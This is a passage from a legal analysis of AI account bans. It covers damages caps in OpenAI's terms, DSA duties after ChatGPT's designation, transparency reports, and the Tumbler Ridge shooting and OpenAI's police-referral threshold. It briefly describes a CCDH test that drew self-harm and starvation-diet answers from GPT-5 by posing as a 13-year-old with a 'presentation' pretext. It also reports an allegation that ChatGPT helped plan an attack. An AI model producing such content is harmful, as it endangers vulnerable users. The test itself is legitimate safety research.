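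Under ordinary contract law, damages are meant to put the injured person where she would have been if the other side had kept its promise. The loss must have been foreseeable when the parties made the contract, and she must prove it with reasonable certainty and take reasonable steps to limit it, such as subscribing to another chatbot. OpenAI's terms also exclude damages for lost profits, goodwill and data, and cap its total liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

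| Loss | Likely position under the terms |
|---|---|
| 26 unused days of a $20 subscription, worth about $17 | Within the cap, but she must show that the ban broke the contract or that the law requires a refund |
| A $3,000 translation job that she could not finish | Excluded as lost profit |
| Three years of saved conversations | Excluded as lost data, though she can request a copy |
| All losses together, after a year at $20 a month | At most $240 |

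Someone who used only the free version could recover at most $100, and any user without a provable loss might win nothing. OpenAI treats subscription payments as non-refundable except where the law requires a refund, but it promises to refund prepaid, unused services if it discontinues a product. When Madbaron asked for a refund, an employee passed the request to another team.

A court would probably enforce the cap if the translator claimed only that OpenAI broke the contract. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that parties may limit liability for a pure breach of contract, but not for wilful injury. A mistaken ban looks more like a pure breach, unless the company knew the ban was wrong and kept it anyway.

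There is a good argument for some cap. Millions of people use ChatGPT free or for a small monthly fee, and OpenAI cannot know which of them have a valuable contract that depends on it. If it had to insure all of them against lost business, it would probably charge more or offer less. That argument doesn't justify keeping the unused part of a subscription fee after a mistaken ban, because OpenAI knows the exact amount.

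The translator may most want the account itself. Courts can order a party to perform a contract when money would be inadequate, but they rarely do, and an order to keep serving one customer would require continuing supervision. Her saved conversations might help her case because she cannot buy them elsewhere, but that argument would be much weaker if OpenAI gave her a copy.

### How common these terms are

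*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the contracts of 86 AI tools. The two law professors combined a venture capital firm's list of the 50 most visited AI websites with a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to follow. They removed products without a suitable public contract and some, such as cloud infrastructure, that raised different copyright questions. Research assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025. At least two of them coded each contract, and the professors resolved disagreements.

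| Term | Tools, of 86 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration clause | 47 | 54.7% |
| Class-action waiver | 44 | 51.2% |
| Jury-trial waiver | 34 | 39.5% |
| Cap on damages or fixed sum | 72 | 83.7% |
| Exclusion of whole categories of damages | 83 | 96.5% |
| Right of the provider alone to change the terms | 76 | 88.4% |

OpenAI's current consumer terms contain all six. They are more generous than many others in some respects. They let users opt out of arbitration, which Newman and Sawicki found in only a few arbitration clauses. They also promise notice of harmful changes, while 47 of the 86 contracts let a party change the terms without meaningful notice. Small-claims exceptions were common, appearing in 31 of the 47 contracts with arbitration clauses. Fixed-sum caps ranged from $50 to $500.

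Arbitration clauses are less common in contracts for AI tools than in other online contracts. The professors compare their results with an earlier survey by Andrea Boyack, who found arbitration clauses in 66% of online contracts and class waivers in 65%. Their paper is inconsistent about the figures for AI tools, giving 54.7% and 51.2% in the results table but 51% and 47% in a footnote to the introduction. Both pairs are well below Boyack's. Part of the difference may come from the choice of companies, since 19 of the 86 AI contracts named a place outside the United States for resolving disputes.

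The survey counts each product once, so an obscure image generator has as much weight as ChatGPT, and the share of users who are bound to arbitrate could be much higher or lower than 54.7%. The professors also did not study termination clauses, so their figures show how hard it is to contest a developer's decision but not how many developers can close an account without a reason.

Newman and Sawicki recommend that lawmakers void some one-sided terms and consider penalties for companies that use too many of them. They argue that voiding a term may not be enough, because a clause that no court would enforce can still discourage people from complaining. This seems especially likely for account bans. A user who reads that she has waived her rights to a jury, a class action and lost profits may give up before learning that she can take a $17 claim to small-claims court.

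### What courts have decided

No American court appears to have ruled on whether an AI developer wrongly banned a user. Arbitration may be one reason, since its decisions are usually unpublished and don't bind later cases. The small sums at stake are probably another.

Two recent rulings against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, show how a user might at least get a dispute into court. In *Rose v. X.AI*, a subscriber claimed that the company had renewed his $30-a-month plan without making the renewal clear. xAI argued that he had agreed to arbitration when he opened a free account. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reports that on October 22, 2026, a federal judge in California refused to send the case to arbitration because the notice of the terms on the sign-up page was not reasonably conspicuous. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To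 Texas, Judge Says* reports that an August ruling had rejected xAI's attempt to move a privacy lawsuit to Texas because the judge found the notice on both the sign-up and chat screens inadequate.

These rulings depend on the design of Grok's screens, so they do not release ChatGPT users from their own arbitration clause. The subscribers who sued xAI could bring their billing and privacy claims without relying on the terms, but a banned user who sues for breach of the terms can hardly argue that she never agreed to them. To use the same argument, she would need another basis for her claim, such as a consumer-protection law or a separate agreement formed when she paid.

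Cases about social networks suggest another obstacle. In *Murphy v. Twitter* (2021), a California appeal court upheld the dismissal of a writer's lawsuit over her ban, including her contract claim. The court relied mainly on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many lawsuits over how they handle other people's posts. An AI developer might try the same defence, but it fits chatbots less well, because a person who asks a chatbot to translate a letter is not publishing anything.

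German law puts more of the burden of proof on the company. In *Mangels Anhörung unwirksame Löschung von Beiträgen in sozialen Netzwerken* (2026), a Munich appeal court (OLG München) held that a social network must prove good cause for a permanent ban.

The closest American order on an AI account required OpenAI to keep a user out. On April 13, 2026, in Doe's lawsuit, Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered the company to keep her former boyfriend's account locked until May 6, when the court would consider a longer ban. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on April 8, the day before Doe sued. The order was temporary and meant to protect someone who said she was in danger, so the judge did not have to decide whether OpenAI had followed its own rules or what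 it owes a user it bans by mistake.

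## Public law over private rules: ChatGPT under the EU Digital Services Act

When a developer closes the account of a user in the United States, the user depends mostly on the contract. Users in the EU also have the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates how online services write, enforce and report on their own rules. It protects anyone located in the EU, whatever their nationality and wherever the company is based, so Madbaron, the American who lost a ChatGPT account in the Baltics in June 2026, could invoke it. But legislators wrote the DSA mainly for social networks, marketplaces and search engines, and some of its rights for banned users may not cover private conversations with a chatbot.

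### The designation of August 31, 2026

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The Commission can give this status, which carries extra duties, to a service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the category previously contained only Google Search, with 364 million users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million. The Commission takes these figures from the companies and does not vouch for their counting methods.

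The 159.1 million figure counts users of ChatGPT's search function, which searches the web and answers with links. Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* reports that it is an average for the six months ending in March 2026. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer average of 185.6 million for the six months ending in September. Both figures exclude Europeans who use ChatGPT only to chat.

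The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) gave OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to meet the added duties. These duties had therefore not yet begun in early December 2026, although the DSA's general duties for search engines already applied. The Commission will supervise OpenAI together with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, because OpenAI's European company is in Dublin. The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but this may take a long time. The shopping platform Temu received its first DSA fine two years after its designation.

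The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts in conversation and also searches the web. It is less clear how much of the product the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They also mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging, so a designation can cover only part of an app. They argue that if ChatGPT's designation covers only search, the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

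### Which duties bind which services

The DSA applies to intermediary services, which transmit or store information for their users. It adds duties in layers, according to what a service does and how large it is. In the final text, which the Council of the European Union published in 2022, these articles bear most directly on a company's own rules:

| Article | Whom it binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
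| 14 | All intermediary services | State the rules clearly, and enforce them proportionately and with regard to fundamental rights |
| 15 | All intermediary services except small firms | Report on enforcement at least once a year |
| 17 | Hosting services | Give reasons for removing content or closing an account |
| 20 | Online platforms except small firms | Run a free complaints system with human oversight |
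| 21 | Online platforms except small firms | Take part in outside dispute settlement |
| 34 and 35 | Very large platforms and search engines | Assess and reduce systemic risks |

A hosting service stores information that its users provide, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads that information to the public, as a social network does. The law defines a search engine as an intermediary service, so Articles 14 and 15 bind OpenAI at least for ChatGPT's search function.

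#### Clear terms and proportionate enforcement

Under Article 14, OpenAI's terms must explain its restrictions on what users provide, the tools it uses to enforce them, the role of human review and the procedure for complaints. OpenAI must also tell users about any significant change. Its notice of the November 2026 revision did not mention its new power to exempt chosen partners from the usage policy. That omission would breach Article 14 only if the power is a significant change for ordinary users, who cannot benefit from it.

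Article 14 also requires a company to apply its restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' rights, including freedom of expression. This concerns how a company enforces a rule more than what the rule prohibits. OpenAI can still forbid things that the law allows, but it would struggle to defend a permanent ban for one minor breach when a warning would have been enough.

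From January, OpenAI must also publish a short summary of its terms, including the available remedies, and translate the terms into the official languages of every EU country where it offers ChatGPT. An independent auditor will have to check each year whether the company meets its duties, including the duty to enforce its terms proportionately. The audit does not require a user complaint, which matters because most banned users never appeal.

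#### Systemic risks

Articles 34 and 35 deal with risks to society at large. OpenAI will have to assess how its service could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and people's wellbeing. The assessment must cover the company's terms and how it enforces them, and the law lists changing either as a possible remedy.

A usage policy can create risks when it is enforced too loosely or too strictly. Under OpenAI's rule on eating disorders, loose enforcement may let a teenager get a starvation diet, while strict enforcement may silence people who want to discuss their recovery. Article 35 requires companies to consider fundamental rights when they choose a remedy, but they may still face more pressure to enforce strictly, because regulators and the press are far more likely to notice a harmed teenager than a thousand adults who lost their accounts.

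Researchers may help correct that imbalance. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the designation lets approved researchers request OpenAI's internal data to study systemic risks. A researcher studying freedom of expression could ask for a sample of bans and check how many were justified, to estimate an error rate that can't be calculated from the totals developers publish.

### Is ChatGPT also a host and a platform?

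The DSA lists three types of intermediary service: mere conduits, such as internet providers; caching services, which store data briefly to speed up its transmission; and hosting services. It does not specify which type a search engine is. The classification matters to banned users because only hosting services have to give reasons for a ban.

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and online platform, and that both are kinds of hosting service. "Hybrid" means more here than in the Commission's announcement, which concluded only that ChatGPT qualifies as a search engine. Their argument has four steps:

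1. A search engine must belong to one of the three types, because the law's list looks complete and legislators rejected a proposal to list search engines separately. Hosting fits best, since search engines keep users' queries to personalise results.
2. ChatGPT is a search engine when it searches the web. They extend this to answers drawn only from the model's training, because the user gets the same service.
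3. ChatGPT hosts users' prompts. People provide the prompts and implicitly ask OpenAI to store them, since they expect to find old conversations and continue them.
4. ChatGPT is a platform for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users build with their own instructions and files. Their makers can list them publicly, and any registered user can then find and use them.

They accept that private prompts do not make ChatGPT a platform, because OpenAI does not publish them. Users can share a conversation through a link, but ChatGPT has no public directory of shared conversations.

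Lorente and Gardhouse also report the opposing view of Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, who wrote in 2023 that large generative models fall outside the definition of hosting. Users of a social network provide the posts themselves, whereas a chatbot's model produces the text its users request. The three scholars also cite *L'Oréal v eBay*, a 2011 ruling in which the EU's highest court held that an online marketplace can lose a host's legal protection if it actively promotes its sellers' offers. A company that writes the content itself is even less like a neutral host than such a marketplace.

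That objection is convincing for ChatGPT's answers but weaker for users' prompts, because OpenAI usually bans people for content they provided themselves by typing or uploading it. The eBay ruling also concerned when a host is liable for its users' content, not whether it owes them reasons for a ban.

The argument that ChatGPT hosts prompts relies on treating the use of a service as an implicit request for storage. By that standard, an online tax calculator that remembers its last inputs would also be a hosting service, and the category would cover much of the internet. The argument works best for ChatGPT's saved history, which people use much like a folder of documents. It works less well for temporary chats, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days although the user has chosen not to save them.

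An exception in the law might defeat the claim about custom GPTs. A service is not a platform if public sharing is a minor, purely ancillary feature that for technical reasons cannot work without the main service. Custom GPTs cannot run without ChatGPT, so the dispute would be about whether they are minor. The searchable store with a leaderboard suggests that they are not, but OpenAI has not published how many Europeans use them.

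### What a banned user can demand

Suppose the translator from Ohio lives in Lisbon instead, and OpenAI closes her account over a thriller she was translating.

Some of her rights do not depend on whether ChatGPT is a host. OpenAI must give her a way to contact it that does not rely solely on automated tools. Its designated contact point for EU users is an AI chat window on its help site, and it also lists a phone number, but with a North American toll-free prefix. Whether this is enough probably depends on how easily she can reach a person.

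She can also complain to Portugal's DSA regulator, which can pass the case to Ireland. Her complaint is unlikely to lead to action, judging by Germany's regulator, which acted on 1.3% of complaints in its first year, according to PPC Land. If OpenAI broke the DSA and this caused her a loss, she can claim compensation under national law. EU rules generally let consumers sue in their home country, whereas OpenAI's American terms send most disputes to arbitration.

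The banned user probably has a right to be told why she was banned, but this is unsettled. If ChatGPT hosts her saved conversations, OpenAI must tell her by the date of the ban which term she broke, which facts it relied on, why her content broke the term, whether it used automated tools, and how she can contest the decision. The explanation must be specific enough for her to contest the decision effectively, so naming only a category such as "Mass Casualty Weapons" would probably not be enough.

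OpenAI describes its practice more loosely in *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, which says the company "may notify you with details and reasons" and "may reassess" after an appeal. The page applies worldwide, so OpenAI may do more for Europeans than it promises there. But the page does not mention that Europeans could have a legal right to be given reasons, nor does it mention outside dispute settlement.

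Her rights under Articles 20 and 21 are more doubtful, because those articles bind only online platforms. If they applied, she would have at least six months to complain to OpenAI free of charge. OpenAI could not leave the decision to software alone and would have to give reasons for the outcome. She could then take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, which would normally decide within 90 days, or up to 180 in very complex cases. She would pay nothing or a nominal fee, and if she won, OpenAI would cover the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. The body could not force OpenAI to restore her account, but she could still go to court.

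The text of the Act arguably gives the translator these rights even though her chats were private. A single account gives access to all of ChatGPT, so the ban also shuts her out of the store for custom GPTs. If the store makes OpenAI a platform provider, then OpenAI has closed a platform user's account, a decision Article 20 covers. But according to a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles), each set of duties applies only to the services within its scope when a company offers several. That favours treating the private chats separately.

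Articles 17, 20 and 21 cover bans based on information that the user provided, such as a prompt or an uploaded file. They are harder to apply when a developer closes an account because of the holder's age or where the holder lives.

| Why OpenAI closed the account | Right to reasons | Right to a complaint and outside settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in a saved private chat | Likely | Doubtful |
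| A public custom GPT that broke the usage policy | Very likely | Likely |
| Posts on OpenAI's public developer forum | Yes | Yes |
| An unsupported location or a failed age check | Unlikely | Unlikely |

A user who gets no explanation does not know which row applies to her, so she cannot tell whether OpenAI owed her one. The law also does not require reasons in cases of "deceptive high-volume commercial content", or spam. This partly addresses the concern that explanations would help people who run fraudulent accounts for a living.

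OpenAI accepts that it has some of a platform's duties. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. It does not say whether these include bans over private chats, and no EU court appears to have decided the question.

### What the developers' reports count

Article 15 requires companies to publish several figures that are missing from Anthropic's worldwide totals. They must break down their enforcement actions by type of violation, detection method and penalty. They must also report the number of complaints and reversals, the median time to a decision, and indicators of how accurate their automated tools are. From 2027, OpenAI will have to report every six months instead of once a year.

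According to its cover letter, OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search function, custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1, for users in the EU. The letter does not list the API or the coding agent Codex. Two recording practices described in the letter make bans harder to count. OpenAI records warnings to users under "Provision of the service Suspension", so some reported suspensions did not interrupt anyone's access. It also counts each action separately, so one forbidden upload can add both a removal and an account closure to the totals.

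In its report for 2024, OpenAI said that it based all the enforcement it started on its own initiative on its terms, and none on the law. It checks content against its own rules first, and considers the law only if the content passes and somebody has alleged that it is illegal. OpenAI can therefore record clearly criminal material as a breach of contract, so the figures are a poor measure of how much illegal activity it finds.

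In its 2024 report, OpenAI disclosed little about moderation mistakes. It cited a 42% improvement in its moderation software over the previous version on an internal test, but a relative improvement doesn't show how often the software is wrong. For account closures, OpenAI described how it trains and checks its human reviewers but gave no error rate. It also said that a person reviews appeals against closures, which seems inconsistent with forum users' belief in 2026 that only software had read their appeals.

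Anthropic interprets the scope of the Digital Services Act differently from OpenAI, which lists ChatGPT itself among the services in its report. Anthropic's report covers only some features of Claude.ai, and its overview does not name them. Anthropic's data includes its own detections and web addresses that its outside search provider blocked at its direction. If Anthropic regards ordinary conversations with Claude as outside the law, many bans of Europeans may be missing from its report, and its totals would not be comparable with OpenAI's.

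The reports are also easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* prominently displays how many government requests and child-safety reports the company handled in early 2026, but not how many bans it issued. A reader looking for that number has to open the European spreadsheets.

### A test of OpenAI's reporting channel

The DSA also regulates complaints about content a company has left up. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group, tested how OpenAI handles reports from European users. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers opened an account as Mimi, a fictional 13-year-old girl from Dublin, and used a VPN to appear to be in Ireland. On September 16 they held two conversations with GPT-5, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. When the model did not readily answer, they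 sometimes said the material was for a presentation.

The next day the researchers picked the 20 most harmful answers, which included a fictional suicide note and a five-day plan of about 500 calories a day. They reported each one separately through OpenAI's online form, under "Violence and self-harm", and watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI replied once, after seven days, and did not say which report it was answering.

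The result reflects badly on OpenAI's communication with users, but it is weak evidence that the company broke the law. Article 16 requires hosting services to confirm receipt of reports of illegal content and tell the sender what they decided. Most of the answers CCDH reported were probably harmful but legal, and the researchers did not choose a category for illegal content. The model had also written the answers, so it is again unclear whether ChatGPT hosts them. All 20 reports came from one account on one day, so OpenAI may have grouped them as a single case. It may also have read the reports without replying.

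*ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025) covered CCDH's findings while the Commission was still considering the designation. CCDH did not test appeals by banned users. A similar experiment on bans would be harder to run because researchers would have to break OpenAI's rules to get banned, or recruit people who had lost real accounts.

### How appeals work on social networks

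Social networks show what Articles 20 and 21 can achieve where they clearly apply. According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million decisions through online platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, about 50 million. Kieran Maynard's *DSA appeals do they work*, an analysis of the platforms' reports, found that platforms reversed about four in ten appealed decisions in the second half of 2025. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and Google account for most of those complaints, and companies define a complaint differently.

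Anthropic reversed about 11% of appealed bans worldwide in early 2026. The difference between this rate and the European figures does not show that Anthropic's reviewers are stricter or its bans more accurate, because most decisions on social networks concern a single post or advertisement, and a platform risks less by restoring one than a developer does by reopening a banned account. The European figures show that large companies can review millions of appeals and acknowledge mistakes in a substantial share of them.

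Platforms do not always cooperate with outside dispute settlement. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, reviews disputes between users and social networks. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* says that between November 2024 and August 2025, more than three-quarters of its decisions went against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. That total includes default decisions, in which the user won because the platform had not sent the disputed content. A default decision therefore does not show that the platform's original decision was wrong.

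In its *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe still describes a "large number" of default decisions and many frustrated users. It asks platforms to send the disputed content and to ensure users can challenge account suspensions. Suspensions are especially hard to review from outside. A user can send a copy of a deleted post, but the evidence for a suspension may be months of activity and internal signals that only the company holds.

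The problem would probably be worse for a chatbot. Only the translator and OpenAI saw her conversations. OpenAI would have to give an outside reviewer the conversation, the flag and the rule, and some of this material could be private or dangerous. The body's decisions are not binding, so OpenAI could also refuse to follow one it disliked, though platforms must publish how often they carry out such decisions.

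### Data protection and unfair terms

Two older areas of EU law apply whether or not ChatGPT is a host or a platform. The first, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives the translator the right to a copy of her personal data, normally within a month. Besides her conversations, this can include records that OpenAI made about her, such as the flags that led to the ban, so a request may reveal what the ban notice left out. The company may withhold some of these records to protect trade secrets or other people.

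The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where a company may make such decisions, for example because a contract requires them, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied this rule to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. A translator who needs ChatGPT for her work could more easily argue that a ban affects her significantly than someone who uses it for recipes. The rule would not help her if an OpenAI employee had genuinely reviewed the case before the ban.

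Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. Its list of terms that may be unfair includes those that let a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless it has serious grounds, and those that let a company keep payment for services not yet supplied when it ends the contract. The translator could use the second example to reclaim what she paid for the unused part of her subscription. But if she subscribed for her business, she may not count as a consumer, and the directive would then not protect her.

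## After the ban: the Tumbler Ridge account and the question of telling the police

A ban can matter to people who have never used the service if the conduct behind it suggests that the user may hurt someone. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The company considered telling the police but decided not to. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself.

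### From the flag to the shooting

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, about how the company had handled the account. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI found a violation and closed the account, but it did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

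Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her.

The shooting began at her home, where she killed her mother and younger brother. At the local secondary school she killed five students and an educational assistant. She also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

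CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that the police already knew the shooter, having been in contact with her several times and apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) reports that they had also temporarily removed guns from her home.

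After the shooting, OpenAI gave the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) information about the banned account. It discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and reported that to the RCMP too. In the spring, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

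### Who decided against a referral

OpenAI and the people suing it agree that its staff discussed going to the police, but disagree about who decided against it and why. OpenAI told reporters that its staff considered a referral and concluded that the conversations did not warrant one. The government of British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leadership refused, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*.

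Mark Stacey's wife, Shannda Aviugana-Durand, was the educational assistant killed at the school. In a complaint filed on December 8, 2026, he alleges that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations Team recommended a referral and was turned down twice, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

| Question | OpenAI's position | Plaintiffs' allegation |
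|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | Staff considered a referral and decided against it; Altman was not involved | Investigators recommended a referral and leadership refused |
| Why? | It saw no credible and imminent planning | Leaders worried about the company's reputation and valuation, which OpenAI denies |
| How did she return? | She had a second account, which OpenAI found after the shooting | She created it on the same device as the first |
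| How did ChatGPT respond to her? | It declined more than 1,800 prompts and urged professional help over 500 times | It encouraged her and helped with planning |

The two versions of the decision may conflict less than they seem to. O'Leary wrote that "we" did not identify credible and imminent planning. That could accurately describe the company's conclusion even if the investigators had argued for the opposite one. Internal messages would probably show whether they did, and the plaintiffs could demand them if the case goes forward. No court has tested the allegations.

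If reviewers and executives applied the same threshold but reached different conclusions, OpenAI would have to decide who has the final say and whether someone responsible for the company's reputation should take part in the decision, as well as setting a better threshold.

### The threshold in June 2025

OpenAI says on its website that a small trained team reviews the conversations of users who may be planning to harm others. If the reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company "may refer it to law enforcement". OpenAI has therefore not promised to report a case even when it meets this threshold.

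A threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and be able to carry it out, and imminent if the violence may happen soon. O'Leary's description of the later changes suggests that reviewers had looked for a target, a means and a time in the conversations themselves.

Few of the conversations made public so far can be dated to before the ban. Johnson (2026), in *‘Barbie with a body count’*, quotes one from spring 2025, in which Van Rootselaar wrote that she thought about committing a mass casualty attack or attacking the police. ChatGPT replied that many people have violent thoughts they do not intend to act on. She answered that she enjoyed the thoughts and sometimes considered acting on them, but "I just haven't". The exchange is alarming and mentions the police as a possible target, but it includes no specific place, weapon or date.

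Other messages quoted in the complaint come much closer to the threshold. She told ChatGPT that she had access to firearms and, in another exchange, that she was going to carry out a shooting at West Edmonton Mall. Johnson does not date these messages. The reviewers of June 2025 could not have seen them if she sent them from the second account, but if she sent them from the first, OpenAI's claim that it saw no credible and imminent planning would be much harder to believe.

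OpenAI may have applied the imminence requirement in its rule correctly, since the attack came about eight months later, but that is a good reason to doubt the rule. The police have the most time to intervene when someone is seriously considering violence but has not picked a day, and a strict imminence test excludes those cases. The ban made the problem worse, because Van Rootselaar could no longer write anything on the closed account that would later have met the threshold.

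### The threshold after the change

O'Leary's letter is dated February 26, 2026, two days after she and her colleagues met Solomon and three other ministers. She wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible", because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases. She wrote that under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered the account today.

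The new threshold still includes the word "imminent", and the main change seems to be in the evidence OpenAI requires. A user who writes for weeks about wanting to shoot people and mentions a gun at home, but never a place or a day, would probably have fallen short of the threshold in June 2025 and might now be referred to the police. OpenAI has not published examples of cases it would and would not refer, so users cannot tell what would lead it to contact the police.

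O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which was before the shooting. If the criteria were already loose enough by then to cover Van Rootselaar's account, OpenAI could have reviewed its earlier bans for violence and referred her to the police. O'Leary did not say whether OpenAI had reviewed those bans. A developer that lowers its threshold for referrals has good reason to recheck the cases it closed under the old one, since the people it banned may still be dangerous.

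OpenAI also promised Canada a direct point of contact for the police, referrals to local helplines, better detection of returning users, and periodic reviews of the sensitivity of its automated violence detection. The ministers obtained these commitments within two days of the meeting, far faster than Parliament could have passed a law, but they are voluntary and OpenAI can drop them.

### The lawsuits

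Thirty new plaintiffs, including survivors, joined the litigation in early September 2026, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it walked away from mediation. A federal judge in San Francisco is hearing the consolidated cases.

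British Columbia filed its own suit there on September 21. The province accuses OpenAI of negligence for failing to notify the police, and of presenting ChatGPT as safe when its protections were inadequate and unenforced. It is seeking compensation, and officials say any proceeds will support the town, including building a new school. OpenAI responded with a short statement of sympathy and said it was committed to working with governments and the police.

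OpenAI had argued the week before that the families' claims belong in British Columbia because many of the witnesses and records are there and the case involves local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, replied that the decision not to report was made in the United States. Money is probably another consideration, since Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, while American juries can award far more.

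The families are not suing under OpenAI's terms of service, so the arbitration clause and the cap on damages that a banned user would face should not apply to them.

#### Does a developer owe anything to strangers?

American law does not usually require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman and killed her about two months later. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

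Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the same court limited this duty. The county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed one. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim.

In its motion to dismiss, which EconoTimes dates to December 6, OpenAI says that more than 10,000 messages contain no reference to the school or to any plaintiff, which fits this limit. OpenAI can also argue that it is not a therapist and never agreed to treat anyone. The plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI assigned trained people to read the conversations specifically to decide whether to call the police, which an ordinary software seller does not do.

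They would also have to show that a call would have made a difference. British Columbia argues, "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Officers had already removed guns from Van Rootselaar's home and might have taken a new warning seriously. But several earlier interventions had not prevented the attack, so a call might not have either.

OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment, citing its users' "right to receive information and ideas". That defence is aimed at the claims about ChatGPT's answers. It is a poor fit for the failure to report, because a call to the RCMP would not have kept any information from a user. The figure of 1,800 declined prompts is also an imperfect defence. It is evidence that the model often refused, but it also means that one person sent a great many requests that the software classed as unacceptable.

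The plaintiffs may have trouble using O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account. American federal courts generally do not admit safety improvements made after an injury as proof of negligence, because doing so could discourage companies from making them. The rule does not cover improvements made before the injury, so the plaintiffs have a reason to find out when OpenAI changed its criteria.

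#### The state of the case

On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all the chat logs secret. She found a blanket seal inappropriate because the press had already published many of the conversations, and noted that neither the RCMP nor British Columbia had asked for one. Conversations with guidance on weapons and explosives remain sealed for now, and the rest became public on December 8. EconoTimes reports that the hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss is set for February 11, 2027. The court has not ruled on the company's liability.

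Corley also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. This federal law generally bars the services it covers from disclosing the contents of users' communications, but allows disclosure in emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. Her finding does not settle the question for other cases. But if the Act does not cover chatbots, Americans have less legal protection when they talk to one than when they send email, and depend more on the developer's own rules about when it will go to the police.

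### Laws on reporting threats

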